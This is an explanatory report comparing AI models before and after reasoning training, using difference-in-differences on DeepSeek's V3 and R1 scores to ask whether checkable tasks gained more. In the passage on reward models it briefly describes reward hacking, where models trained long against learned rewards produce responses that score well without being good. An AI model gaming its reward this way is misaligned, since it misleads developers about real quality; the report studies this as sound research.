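# Did reasoning training help most where answers can be checked? Comparing AI models before and after, domain by domain

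## The claim and the test

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time, using patterns learned from a vast body of existing text. Since late 2024, developers have trained many of these models further by having them write out a long chain of reasoning and give an answer, then rewarding them if a computer program finds the answer correct. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. They solve far more competition mathematics and programming problems than earlier models. It is less clear whether they also write better letters or give better advice. Finding out would help test the widely held view that AI progresses fastest where answers are easy to check.

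A comparison between two OpenAI models prompted the question. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, reported large gains over the company's chat model GPT-4o in mathematics, programming and science. But on some language tasks, people who compared anonymised responses did not prefer those from o1-preview, an early version of o1. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers GPT-4o the likely predecessor of o1, so the comparison looks like a before and after.

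### From base model to reasoning model

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens from ordinary web pages and e-books, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on the reasoning models it built on top. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the web.

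Chat training turns the base model into a chat model in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues the same prediction exercise on a much smaller, curated set of prompts with good responses. The second is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which response they would prefer. The developer then trains the chat model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) dates both stages to about 2022 and says that, together with pretraining, they were the stable recipe all laboratories followed until the start of 2025.

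Reasoning training is the newest stage. On Karpathy's account, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, or RLVR, became a major part of the recipe during 2025. The procedure in *DeepSeek-R1* runs as follows. For each question the model writes 16 attempts. A rule marks every attempt: with a mathematics problem, a program compares the final answer with the known result, and with a programming problem it runs the submitted code against a set of test cases. (A second reward, of equal weight, goes to attempts that keep to the required format.) Each attempt then receives an "advantage":

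advantage = (reward of this attempt − mean reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16 rewards

The training step makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. Suppose, leaving format aside, that 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1 while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation a little over 0.4, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 succeed, or all 16 fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Nobody marks the reasoning itself, so the model is free to write whatever leads to more right answers before it gives its answer.

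Developers sometimes depart from this order. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model, without chat training first. For its main model, DeepSeek-R1, it first trained on thousands of example conversations, then applied RLVR, fine-tuned again on both reasoning and non-reasoning data, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that combined rule-based rewards with reward models.

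In the training algorithm, a verifiable reward and a reward model both turn a response into a number. A program that compares a number with an answer key has little room for error. A reward model, however, gives a learned estimate of what people like, and long training against it tends to produce responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on rule-based rewards for 10,400 steps. In the last round for R1, it used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. The company also wrote that dependable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing.

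### The claim and its rivals

If a developer can train for a long time against one kind of reward and only briefly against the other, the first kind of task should improve more. In July 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei generalized this expectation in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Some tasks, such as sudoku, are much quicker to check than to solve, while an essay can take longer to fact-check than to write. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. For a task to be highly verifiable, people must agree on what a good solution is, and checks must take seconds, run in large numbers at once and closely match the solution's real quality. It also helps if the checks can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. Developers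 can make some tasks verifiable by preparing an answer key or a good set of test cases. Wei expects a "jagged edge" of intelligence, with AI much stronger on verifiable tasks.

Karpathy (2025), in *Verifiability*, reaches a similar view by analogy with earlier computing. In the 1980s, the best predictor of whether a computer would take over a task was whether a programmer could specify it exactly, as with bookkeeping or typing. Now, he argues, the best predictor is whether a model can practise the task. To practise, the model needs an environment where it can start afresh after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and have each one rewarded automatically. Without these conditions, progress has to come from imitation or from skills that carry over from other tasks. Karpathy lists mathematics and code among the tasks where models improve quickly, and creative and strategic work among those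 where they lag.

Neither essay measures the difference. Wei's evidence is that AI has so far solved most of the proposed benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), and that most of these are easy to verify. But he also observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four of his criteria, which rather weakens the argument, because it leaves almost no hard-to-verify benchmarks on which AI could have done worse. "Proportional" is also hard to take literally, since verifiability has no unit. A more modest claim is testable: reasoning training improved performance more on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones, where there is no reference answer and quality is a matter of judgement.

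Even if that is true, checkability may not be the reason, since mathematics and letter-writing differ in many other ways. The gains may depend on how much multi-step deduction a task needs. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* calculates that a model with a 2% chance of error at each of 50 steps gets the right answer only about 36% of the time. Training that grades the final answer therefore has most to offer on tasks with many steps. The gains may instead depend on where laboratories spent their effort. Karpathy himself came close to saying this in a 2026 talk, quoted in Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*: "If you’re in the circuits that were part of the RL, you fly." Or the gains may reflect the choice of tests, because benchmarks tend to consist of closed-ended, easily verified tasks, and Epoch AI points out that reasoning models excel at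 exactly these tasks.

The explanation that gains depend on how much effort laboratories put into a field only partly competes with the explanation that they depend on checkability. A laboratory may well concentrate on mathematics because it is easy to check, in which case checkability leads to gains by attracting effort. Effort is a separate explanation if laboratories chose mathematics and code for some other reason. Epoch AI mentions two such reasons, that people find success in these fields impressive and that programming is worth a lot of money.

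### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a model scores 40 on a set of mathematics problems and its successor, after reasoning training, scores 70. The 30-point rise combines any effect of reasoning training with the effects of everything else the developer changed between the two releases, such as better data or a larger network. Economists have the same difficulty when a government changes a law, because other things in the economy change at the same time. Their standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which uses a group the law did not affect to estimate what would have happened without it.

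The classic case concerns the minimum wage. On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while neighbouring Pennsylvania kept the old rate. Card and Krueger (1994), in *Minimum Wages and Employment*, surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania shortly before the rise and again seven to eight months after it. Average employment in the New Jersey restaurants went from 20.4 to 21.0 full-time-equivalent workers, which on its own looks like no effect at all. In Pennsylvania, though, it fell from 23.3 to 21.2. Card and Krueger suspected that the worsening regional economy was to blame, and if so New Jersey's restaurants should have shrunk too. The estimate is one change minus the other:

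effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

For New Jersey this came to a relative gain of 2.76 workers per restaurant, or 13%, where standard theory predicted a loss. Card and Krueger then checked their comparison group against a second one, the New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more and so should hardly have been affected by the law. Among restaurants with figures for both dates, this second group lost 2.16 workers on average, almost the same as the 2.28 lost in Pennsylvania.

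Neumark and Wascher challenged this finding in *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment*. They repeated the comparison with payroll records instead of survey answers and found that employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania. Both teams subtracted one state's change from the other's, but they disagreed about the employment data, and subtraction can't settle that. Comparing AI models' gains across domains will have the same problem if the score for open-ended writing is a poor measure of writing.

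Here is the calculation for two AI models, with invented scores out of 100:

| | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable tasks | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| Open-ended tasks | 50 | 60 | 10 |
| Verifiable minus open-ended | −10 | 10 | **20** |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 20 points. If verifiable tasks had gained only as much as open-ended ones, the later model would have scored 40 + 10 = 50 on them, but it scored 70. The later model's scores alone show a gap of only 10 points between the two kinds of task, because verifiable tasks started out behind. If we looked only at verifiable tasks, we would credit reasoning training with all 30 points they gained.

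With more than two domains it is convenient to write the comparison as a regression:

score = α(domain) + ζ × later + β × (verifiable × later) + error

The variable "later" is 1 for the later model and 0 for the earlier one, and "verifiable" is 1 for a verifiable domain and 0 for an open-ended one. Each domain has its own starting level, α, because some tests are harder than others. The term ζ is the gain that all domains share, and β, the coefficient on the interaction, is the extra gain in the verifiable ones. In the invented example, α is 40 for verifiable tasks and 50 for open-ended tasks, ζ is 10 and β is 20. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) note in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that with two groups and two periods, ordinary least squares gives the same β as the double subtraction. The regression also provides a standard error, which gives some idea of how far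 chance could account for the result.

The usual formulas for the standard error, however, assume many independent groups on each side, and Roth and colleagues warn that they can perform poorly when there are few. An AI comparison might use 5,000 questions but cover only three verifiable domains and two open-ended ones. To test whether verifiable domains *in general* gain more, the sample size is much closer to five than to 5,000. For such cases, Roth and colleagues mention permutation and bootstrap methods, which estimate the uncertainty by reshuffling or resampling the data.

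### Applying the design to AI models

In the AI version of the test, task domains replace the two states, model versions replace the two survey dates, and reasoning training replaces the law. The analogy is imperfect because New Jersey's law applied only within the state, whereas reasoning training changes a single set of parameters that the later model uses for every response, whether a proof or a birthday poem. A domain therefore counts as "treated" if the developer rewarded the model on tasks of that kind. Even so, some open-ended tasks will have received a little treatment. For example, DeepSeek-R1's training included 400 steps with preference-based reward, so a comparison that used R1 would compare heavily treated domains with lightly treated ones.

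A positive β would not show which explanation is right, either. If the verifiable domains in the sample are also the ones that require long deductions and the ones that laboratories worked on hardest, all three explanations predict a positive β. Telling them apart requires domains that have some of these features but not others.

For β to measure even the effect of reasoning training, several assumptions have to hold. The best known is parallel trends, which Roth and colleagues state as the assumption that the average outcomes of the two groups would have moved in parallel if the treatment had not occurred. The groups can start at different levels, so it does not matter that verifiable tasks began at 40 and open-ended ones at 50. But an ordinary successor model without reasoning training would have to have gained equally on both. Suppose mathematics was already improving faster, and such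 a successor would have gained 18 points on verifiable tasks and 10 on open-ended ones. Then 8 of the 20 points in the estimate come from the older trend, and only 12 come from reasoning training. Nobody can observe a successor that was never built, so the evidence for this assumption is always indirect.

The earlier model must also have had no reasoning training, a condition economists call no anticipation. A chat model whose fine-tuning data included long worked solutions has already had part of that training. It starts with a higher score on verifiable tasks, so the measured gain is too small.

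*MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026) lists no spillover as the third crucial assumption alongside these two, meaning that treating one group must not affect the other group's outcomes. This looks doubtful for AI because both kinds of task share the model's parameters, and the resulting error can go in either direction. If practice at mathematics also makes the model better at planning an essay, and this accounts for 4 of the 10 points gained on open-ended tasks, then both kinds of task would have gained 6 points without reasoning training. The true effect on verifiable tasks is then 24 points, and the estimate of 20 is too low. If reasoning training instead made the model's prose worse and lowered the gain on open-ended tasks by 4 points, both kinds of task would otherwise have gained 14. The true effect is then 16, and the estimate is too high. In both cases, 20 is the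 correct figure for how much the gap between the two kinds of task widened, but not for how much reasoning training added to mathematics.

Subtracting the gain in one domain from the gain in another also assumes a common scale. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) points out that parallel trends can hold for wages and fail for the logarithm of wages. If one group's pay rises from $5 to $6 and another's from $10 to $11, the trends are parallel in dollars, but the first group's percentage gain is twice as large. Wages at least have a natural unit. A mathematics score may be the share of problems solved and a writing score the share of readers who preferred the response, and it is far from obvious that ten points on one equal ten points on the other.

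Last, no other change between the two models may affect the domains unevenly. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) notes that some authors treat this as a separate requirement, called "common shocks". Others fold it into parallel trends. This report treats it separately because AI developers change many things at once. A larger base model that raises every domain's score by 6 points does not affect β, because the 6 points cancel in the subtraction. But if the same release also added mathematics to the pretraining data, and this raised only the verifiable scores, its whole effect would be included in β, and a reader could not detect this from the four numbers in the table.

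## Choosing which two models to compare

The scores of two models reflect everything that differs between them, so the choice of pair decides what the double subtraction measures. There are four kinds of pair to choose from. (A checkpoint, in the last row, is a copy of a model's parameters that the developer saved during training.)

| Pair | Example | What the difference in scores contains |
|---|---|---|
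| Two products of one company | GPT-4o and o1 | Reasoning training and anything else the company changed |
| A base model and a reasoning model built on it | DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero | Reasoning training, including practice at giving a usable answer at all |
| A chat model and a reasoning model built on the same base | DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | One full course of training after pretraining, minus another |
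| Two checkpoints from one development process | R1-Dev1 and R1-Dev2 | One stage of training, given everything that came before it |

A customer choosing between GPT-4o and o1 wants to know how much they differ overall and need not care why, but a researcher testing whether checkable rewards produce faster progress needs two models that differ in almost nothing except those rewards.

### Products with undisclosed ancestry

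Product pairs are the easiest to test, but companies seldom publish which model they built another one from. GPT-4o is only the "likely" predecessor of o1. It is even less certain to be the predecessor of o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, because Epoch AI thinks it very possible that OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4.1. If so, comparing GPT-4o with o3 also measures whatever OpenAI changed between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and β would include the effect of any of those changes that helped programming more than prose.

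Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look like a better pair, partly because users can switch 3.7's thinking mode on and off. Epoch AI treats 3.7 as 3.5 with some reasoning training added, but concedes that this is speculative. Its evidence is that Anthropic calls 3.7, with thinking switched off, an "upgraded version" of 3.5, but an upgrade could just as well include new pretraining data.

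One product name can also cover several models. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in May, August and November 2024, and Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October. Epoch AI compared o1 with the November GPT-4o on science and mathematics questions. The November version came out after o1-preview, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its training used o1's output.

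Scores on factual questions can sometimes expose a bad pair. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of DeepSeek's report, compares the company's models with OpenAI's. On SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, GPT-4o scored 38.2% and o1-mini, a cheaper relative of o1, scored 7.0%. It is not obvious how reasoning training could cause such a large drop, so o1-mini probably had a different and smaller base model. The full o1 scored 47.0%, which is at least compatible with its having been built from GPT-4o. But DeepSeek took o1's results from official reports because it could not easily use the model from mainland China, and its table has no o1 score on either test of open-ended conversation, so the double subtraction can't be completed for GPT-4o and o1 from this table.

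### From V3-Base to R1

DeepSeek named the base model of R1 and published scores for the models it made along the way, which makes R1 the best worked example. *DeepSeek-R1* and the *Nature* supplement describe five models:

1. R1-Zero is V3-Base after RLVR alone.
2. Dev1 is V3-Base after supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. DeepSeek took solutions that R1-Zero had written, kept those with a correct answer and a readable format, and used human annotators and the chat model V3 to rewrite them in a conversational style.
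3. Dev2 is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards, plus a reward for keeping to one language.
4. Dev3 is V3-Base after supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 are reasoning solutions, most of them correct attempts by Dev2 and all of them filtered for correctness. The other 200,000 cover things like writing, factual questions and translation, and partly reuse the data on which DeepSeek had fine-tuned V3.
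5. R1 is Dev3 after a second round of reinforcement learning, which added preference-based rewards near the end.

Only Dev2 and R1 continue from the model before them, although the names suggest that every model does. DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base for both Dev1 and Dev3. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of how R1 reasons, also notes the restart for Dev3. Comparing Dev2 with Dev3 therefore means comparing two separate descendants of V3-Base, though Dev3 learned from Dev2's solutions.

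DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 separately from the same base model, using ordinary chat training for V3.

### The published scores

The table below gives the scores on six tests. AIME 2024 is an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, with numerical answers. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces contain competition programming problems, and the Codeforces figure is the percentage of human contestants that the model beat. IF-Eval tests whether a response obeys instructions about its form, which a program can check. AlpacaEval 2.0 and ArenaHard consist of open-ended requests. DeepSeek scored these two by having a version of GPT-4 compare each response with one from a reference model.

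| Test | V3-Base | V3 | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | – | 36.2 | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Codeforces (percentile) | – | 58.7 | 80.4 | 84.5 | 90.5 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| IF-Eval | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | – | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
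| ArenaHard | – | 85.5 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The AIME figure for V3-Base is the score DeepSeek recorded at the start of R1-Zero's training. The dashes in the same column mean that V3-Base has no scores for AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. Because V3-Base is the true "before" of R1-Zero, nobody can calculate how much RLVR alone changed performance on open-ended requests without those scores.

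This column allows only one comparison, between AIME, where the score rose by 62.3 points from V3-Base to R1-Zero, and IF-Eval, where it fell by 12.0. Both are verifiable, but R1-Zero's format reward covered only the tags around its reasoning and answer, not the many other kinds of formatting instruction in IF-Eval. In this case, being easy to check did not improve the score on a task that the developer left out of the training.

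### Six pairs and their contrasts

For the other pairs, a rough estimate of β is the average gain on the two verifiable tests, AIME and LiveCodeBench, minus the average gain on the two open-ended tests, AlpacaEval and ArenaHard. From V3 to R1, for example, scores rose by 40.6 points on AIME and 29.7 on LiveCodeBench, an average of 35.2. They rose by 17.6 points on AlpacaEval and 6.8 on ArenaHard, an average of 12.2, so the estimate of β is about 23 points.

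| Pair | AIME | LiveCodeBench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 to R1 | +40.6 | +29.7 | +17.6 | +6.8 | **+23** |
| V3 to R1-Zero | +38.7 | +13.8 | −45.3 | −31.9 | **+65** |
| R1-Zero to Dev1 | −18.9 | +7.5 | +25.4 | +23.4 | **−30** |
| Dev1 to Dev2 | +15.0 | +6.0 | +5.7 | −3.8 | **+10** |
| Dev2 to Dev3 | +4.1 | +1.1 | +6.3 | +2.4 | **−2** |
| Dev3 to R1 | +1.7 | +1.3 | +25.5 | +16.7 | **−20** |

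All six rows come from one company, one base model and the same four tests, yet the contrast runs from +65 to −30. The calculation treats a point on AIME as equal to a point on AlpacaEval, which is doubtful, but a better scale would not make the rows agree, because in some rows scores rose more on the open-ended tests than on either verifiable one. A writer could therefore cite the second row as evidence that reasoning training mostly helps with checkable tasks, or the last row as evidence of the opposite.

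The second row is the most misleading. R1-Zero's contrast with V3 is almost three times as large as R1's, even though its gains on the verifiable tests are smaller, because R1-Zero scored far below V3 on the open-ended tests. V3 had been through chat training and R1-Zero had not, so most of the 65 points reflect that missing training. They aren't evidence that RLVR made V3-Base worse at conversation.

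R1-Zero's low scores may also be partly due to how DeepSeek ran the test. To stop long responses from winning on length, DeepSeek showed the judge only the final summary, not the reasoning. When it collected R1-Zero's solutions for the next stage, it found that these summaries contained only the final answer. That may be fine for a competition problem, but it's a poor reply to a request for advice. Training Dev1 on a few thousand rewritten examples then raised the AlpacaEval score from 24.7 to 50.1, which suggests that much of the shortfall was in presentation. Dev1 scored 19 points lower than R1-Zero on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small size of the dataset.

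### What each stage rewarded

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on problems whose answers a rule could check. It used roughly 80,000 such problems across its reasoning models, covering mathematics, programming, science and logic. It left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to verify as correct, so even in mathematics the training covered only checkable problems. R1-Zero's rewards did not encourage warm letters or clear explanations.

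The change from Dev1 to Dev2 comes closest in the series to testing verifiable rewards, because training continued from the same parameters and used rule-based rewards for correctness. AIME rose by 15 points and LiveCodeBench by 6, while one of the two open-ended tests rose and the other fell, leaving their average almost unchanged. DeepSeek concluded that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning greatly improves reasoning but has limited influence on user-preference benchmarks. This fits the claim that checkable tasks gain more, but the 10-point difference in average gains is fragile because it rests on only two tests of each kind.

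Dev3 was trained on a broader mix of data. General material made up 22% of its fine-tuning examples but only about 6% of the text, by the supplement's figures, because the responses were short. All scores rose slightly, and the contrast of −2 is too small to mean much.

The pattern reversed in the last stage, when AlpacaEval rose by 25.5 points and AIME by 1.7. DeepSeek added general requests and preference-based rewards for the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps. Part of the explanation, as DeepSeek says, is that Dev3 had already learned from 600,000 reasoning solutions, so it had less left to gain in mathematics. But the size of the AlpacaEval gain counts against the view that progress needs an answer key, because a learned reward seems to have produced it in a few hundred steps. DeepSeek did not publish scores from just before it added the preference rewards, so the first 1,300 steps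 may also have contributed.

There is also reason to discount the rise on ArenaHard, because DeepSeek trained R1 against a helpfulness reward model that had learned from V3's verdicts on pairs of responses, made using ArenaHard's prompt format. In this format, the judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two responses for helpfulness, relevance and concision, considers creativity where it matters, and chooses one of five verdicts from "significantly better" to "significantly worse". V3 judged each pair four times with the order of the responses shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner.

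So R1's last 400 training steps rewarded answers under something close to ArenaHard's marking scheme. The benchmark's judge was a different model, GPT-4, so R1 could not learn that judge's quirks directly, and people may well like what the scheme rewards. Still, the 16.7-point gain partly reflects training toward that scheme, so it overstates how much R1 improved at conversation in general. R1's AlpacaEval score rose even more without such a close match between training and benchmark, which suggests that the improvement was not confined to one marking scheme. But AlpacaEval also relies on a model judge, and two model judges may favor the same kinds of answers.

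### Earlier models that have already had reasoning training

V3 is also flawed as the "before" model because it had already learned some reasoning from a model of the R1 series. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes this as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a review of the company's models, V3's fine-tuning set had 1.5 million examples. Specialist models derived from internal versions of R1 helped generate the reasoning examples, and an older chat model, DeepSeek-V2.5, supplied the rest. Although R1 was released after V3, Epoch AI notes that the version used for V3 was an earlier one, built on V2.5.

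V3 had therefore received some of the treatment before the comparison began, which violates the no-anticipation condition. DeepSeek reports that the distillation "notably improves" V3's reasoning. It presumably improved V3's letters less, so it raised V3's starting point mainly on tasks whose answers can be checked and made the contrast between V3 and R1 too small.

V3-Base's score of 15.6 on AIME gives some idea of how much too small the contrast is. If V3 would have scored no better than that without the distilled data, R1's gain on AIME would be 64.2 points instead of 40.6, and the contrast would be 35 instead of 23. That correction is probably too generous, since ordinary chat training would have raised the AIME score somewhat too. The calculation also ignores programming, where the distilled data probably helped V3 as well. Still, a correction of up to 12 points is large for an estimate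 of 23.

Dev1 has a milder form of the same problem. It learned from R1-Zero's solutions, so its 59.0 on AIME already reflects indirect reasoning training, and comparing it with Dev2 shows only what further reinforcement learning added.

The practice of training models on the outputs of reasoning models spread quickly. When a reasoning model reaches a correct answer, its written reasoning can be used as a training example for other models, including chat models. The non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok-3 did well on AIME 2025, and Epoch AI takes this as a sign that xAI trained it on such outputs. A strong mathematics score could have other causes, but a chat model released after the first reasoning models is still a doubtful choice for the "before" model unless its developer has described the fine-tuning data.

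Going back to the base model does not remove the problem entirely. DeepSeek says that it did not deliberately include synthetic text in V3-Base's pretraining data, but that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code. V3-Base and R1-Zero share this pretraining, so it cannot create a false difference between them. But it could make V3-Base unusually responsive to RLVR, and a developer with another base model might see smaller gains.

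### Right answers in the wrong form

Using a base model as the "before" model can exaggerate the gain from reasoning training. Base models have had little training in answering questions or in putting the answer where a marking program can find it. If the program can't find a correct answer, it counts the response as wrong. Reasoning training teaches the model where to put the answer, so the score goes up whether or not the model has become any better at the subject.

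*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measures how much of the reported gain arises this way. It takes published pairs of a base model and the same model after RLVR, generates responses from both to multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, and marks each response twice. The first marking uses programs copied from public code, most of which look for the answer inside a "box", a piece of mathematical markup. The second uses a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer in the box or in ordinary text.

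One question asked for a runner's average speed. The base model, Qwen2.5-7B from the Chinese company Alibaba, ended its response with a sentence saying that option B was correct, while the trained model put B in a box. Both were right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marked only the trained model correct. Over 500 science questions of this kind, the gain from training was 30.6 points when scored by that program and 9.8 when scored by one that also accepts unboxed answers.

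Lyu pooled the results for four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters each. The average gain was 22.5 points when scored by the public programs and 4.0 when scored by the tolerant program. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain came from a change in where the model wrote its answer. The share was 77% when language models read the responses independently, and 79% when the prompt asked for the answer in a box.

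The result depends on the marking program and the model. With one public program that also looks for letters in ordinary text, only 56% of the measured gain was due to format. For a pair with 32 billion parameters and a different training recipe, the figure was about 2%, because that base model already put its answers in boxes when asked. Lyu does not claim that the 82% applies to developers' published gains, since he used his own prompts and did not repeat their evaluations. But he surveyed 18 recent releases and found that at least 13 of their 17 results of this type came from programs that extract the answer from generated text.

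This error distorts comparisons across domains because it is uneven. On Lyu's mathematics tests, where both models boxed nearly all the answers they stated, the programs that read only boxes reported almost no false gain. On multiple-choice questions about other subjects, most of the gain was false. If a researcher used such questions as the untreated group and found that mathematics gained 30 points, subtracting the gain on those questions would leave 30 − 22.5 = 7.5 points with the public programs and 30 − 4 = 26 with the tolerant one. From the first figure, the researcher might conclude that practice at mathematics improves nearly everything.

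Format requirements can also hide a model's ability in domains where answers can be checked. Aider-Polyglot is a programming test for which DeepSeek required answers as a "diff", a list of the lines to remove and the lines to add. V3 scored 49.6 and R1-Zero only 12.2, although R1-Zero was well ahead on competition programming. DeepSeek applied little reinforcement learning to software engineering tasks, which may partly explain the low score, but R1-Zero also followed the instructions in fewer than half of IF-Eval's prompts, so it probably lost marks for format too.

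A base model may ramble until it hits the testers' cap on response length, which has the same effect as using the wrong form. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined problems that the trained model solved at least once and the base model never solved in its recorded attempts, at least one of which it left unfinished. Readers who did not know the correct answers picked out 25 decisive steps in the trained models' solutions, and all 25 also appeared in the base models' attempts. In 17 cases the base model stated the step without carrying it through, and in 8 it used the step correctly but went wrong elsewhere. A large gain over a base model may therefore reflect steadier execution more than new ideas.

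Chat models can have this problem too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and found that 24% of the answers lacked the final line the prompt had asked for. RLVR cut that share to 2.5%, while a control run with random rewards brought no improvement. They also trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the data and some starting values. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, and in the weakest run 41% of the answers lacked the requested line, against 10% and 3% in the others. They calculate that, with this much variation, detecting a true difference of 6.3 points would take about 11 runs of each configuration. DeepSeek published one set of scores for each stage of R1. Its much larger runs may vary less, but the 2-point gap between Dev2 and Dev3 is still too small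 to support an argument.

### A checklist for accepting a pair

- The developer has named the model from which the later one started. GPT-4o and o3 fail here. Lyu's rule was stricter: he required a named public base model and RLVR with no fine-tuning or distillation in between, and twelve candidate pairs failed it.
- The earlier model has had no reasoning training, including second-hand training on a reasoning model's outputs. V3 fails, and Grok-3's chat version probably does too.
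- Both models have had the same chat training, or neither has had any. V3 and R1-Zero fail.
- Both models have scores on both kinds of task, from one tester who used the same prompts and length limits. V3-Base and R1-Zero fail because the open-ended scores are missing.
- None of the tests supplied the marking scheme for a reward used in training. ArenaHard fails for R1.
- The tester has named the program that extracts the answers and reported how often it finds one in the earlier model's responses. If the rate is low, mark the same responses again with a more tolerant program before believing the gain.
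- The contrast is larger than the variation between repeated training runs. If there was only one run, treat a difference of a few points as no difference.

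## Sorting tasks into verifiable and open-ended

After accepting a pair of models, a researcher must decide which tests belong in the treated group and which in the comparison group. Competition mathematics and birthday poems are easy to place. Graduate science questions, guessing where someone took a photograph, and writing a story to a fixed word count are harder. Much of the difficulty arises because people use "verifiable" for three different properties.

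### Three meanings of "verifiable"

"Verifiable" sometimes means that the developer trained the model on tasks of that kind and had a program check the answers, as DeepSeek did with competition mathematics. It can also mean that the test has an answer key, so a program can mark it, or that people can easily check such work in practice. One of Wei's examples of the last kind is a website like Instagram. Such a site has no answer key and takes a team of engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works.

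Tasks that are easy to mark with an answer key are often hard to check without one. GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which experts wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. A program with the key can mark them instantly. But *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from outside the field got only 34% right, after spending an average of more than 30 minutes per question with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have given them 25%. Without the key, such people would have little idea whether a model's answer was correct.

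*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of nine models on two puzzles that differ in how easily a solution can be checked. In 3SAT, the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Anyone can check a proposed solution by going through the conditions. In the travelling salesman problem, the model must find the shortest route through a set of points. Measuring a proposed route is easy, but confirming that no shorter one exists means solving the problem, so the researchers computed exact solutions beforehand. A program can mark both puzzles, but only 3SAT is easy to check by hand.

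The table sorts four kinds of task by all three properties. Apriel-Reasoner, in the third row, is a 15-billion-parameter model from ServiceNow AI Research.

| Task and model | Did the developer train on it with a checking program? | Can a program mark the test? | Can people readily check the work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, R1-Zero | Yes | Yes | With the answer at hand |
| Instructions about form (IF-Eval), R1-Zero | No | Yes | Yes |
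| Graduate science (GPQA), Apriel-Reasoner | No | Yes | No |
| A personal letter, R1-Zero | No | No | People disagree about quality |

For difference-in-differences, the training column is the one that matters, because training with a checking program is the treatment. An answer key is only used to measure the results, just as counts of restaurant staff were used to measure the effect of New Jersey's minimum wage. Whether people can check the work matters only indirectly, for instance because it affects how cheaply a developer can collect reliable answers to train on.

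The wider claim that checkability drives progress also assumes that developers train on the tasks that can be checked. Wei writes that being able to verify solutions is equivalent to being able to create an environment for reinforcement learning. That may be true, but a developer who could create one may never have done so. To test whether checkability has an effect by itself, a researcher needs tasks that a program could mark but that the developer left out of training.

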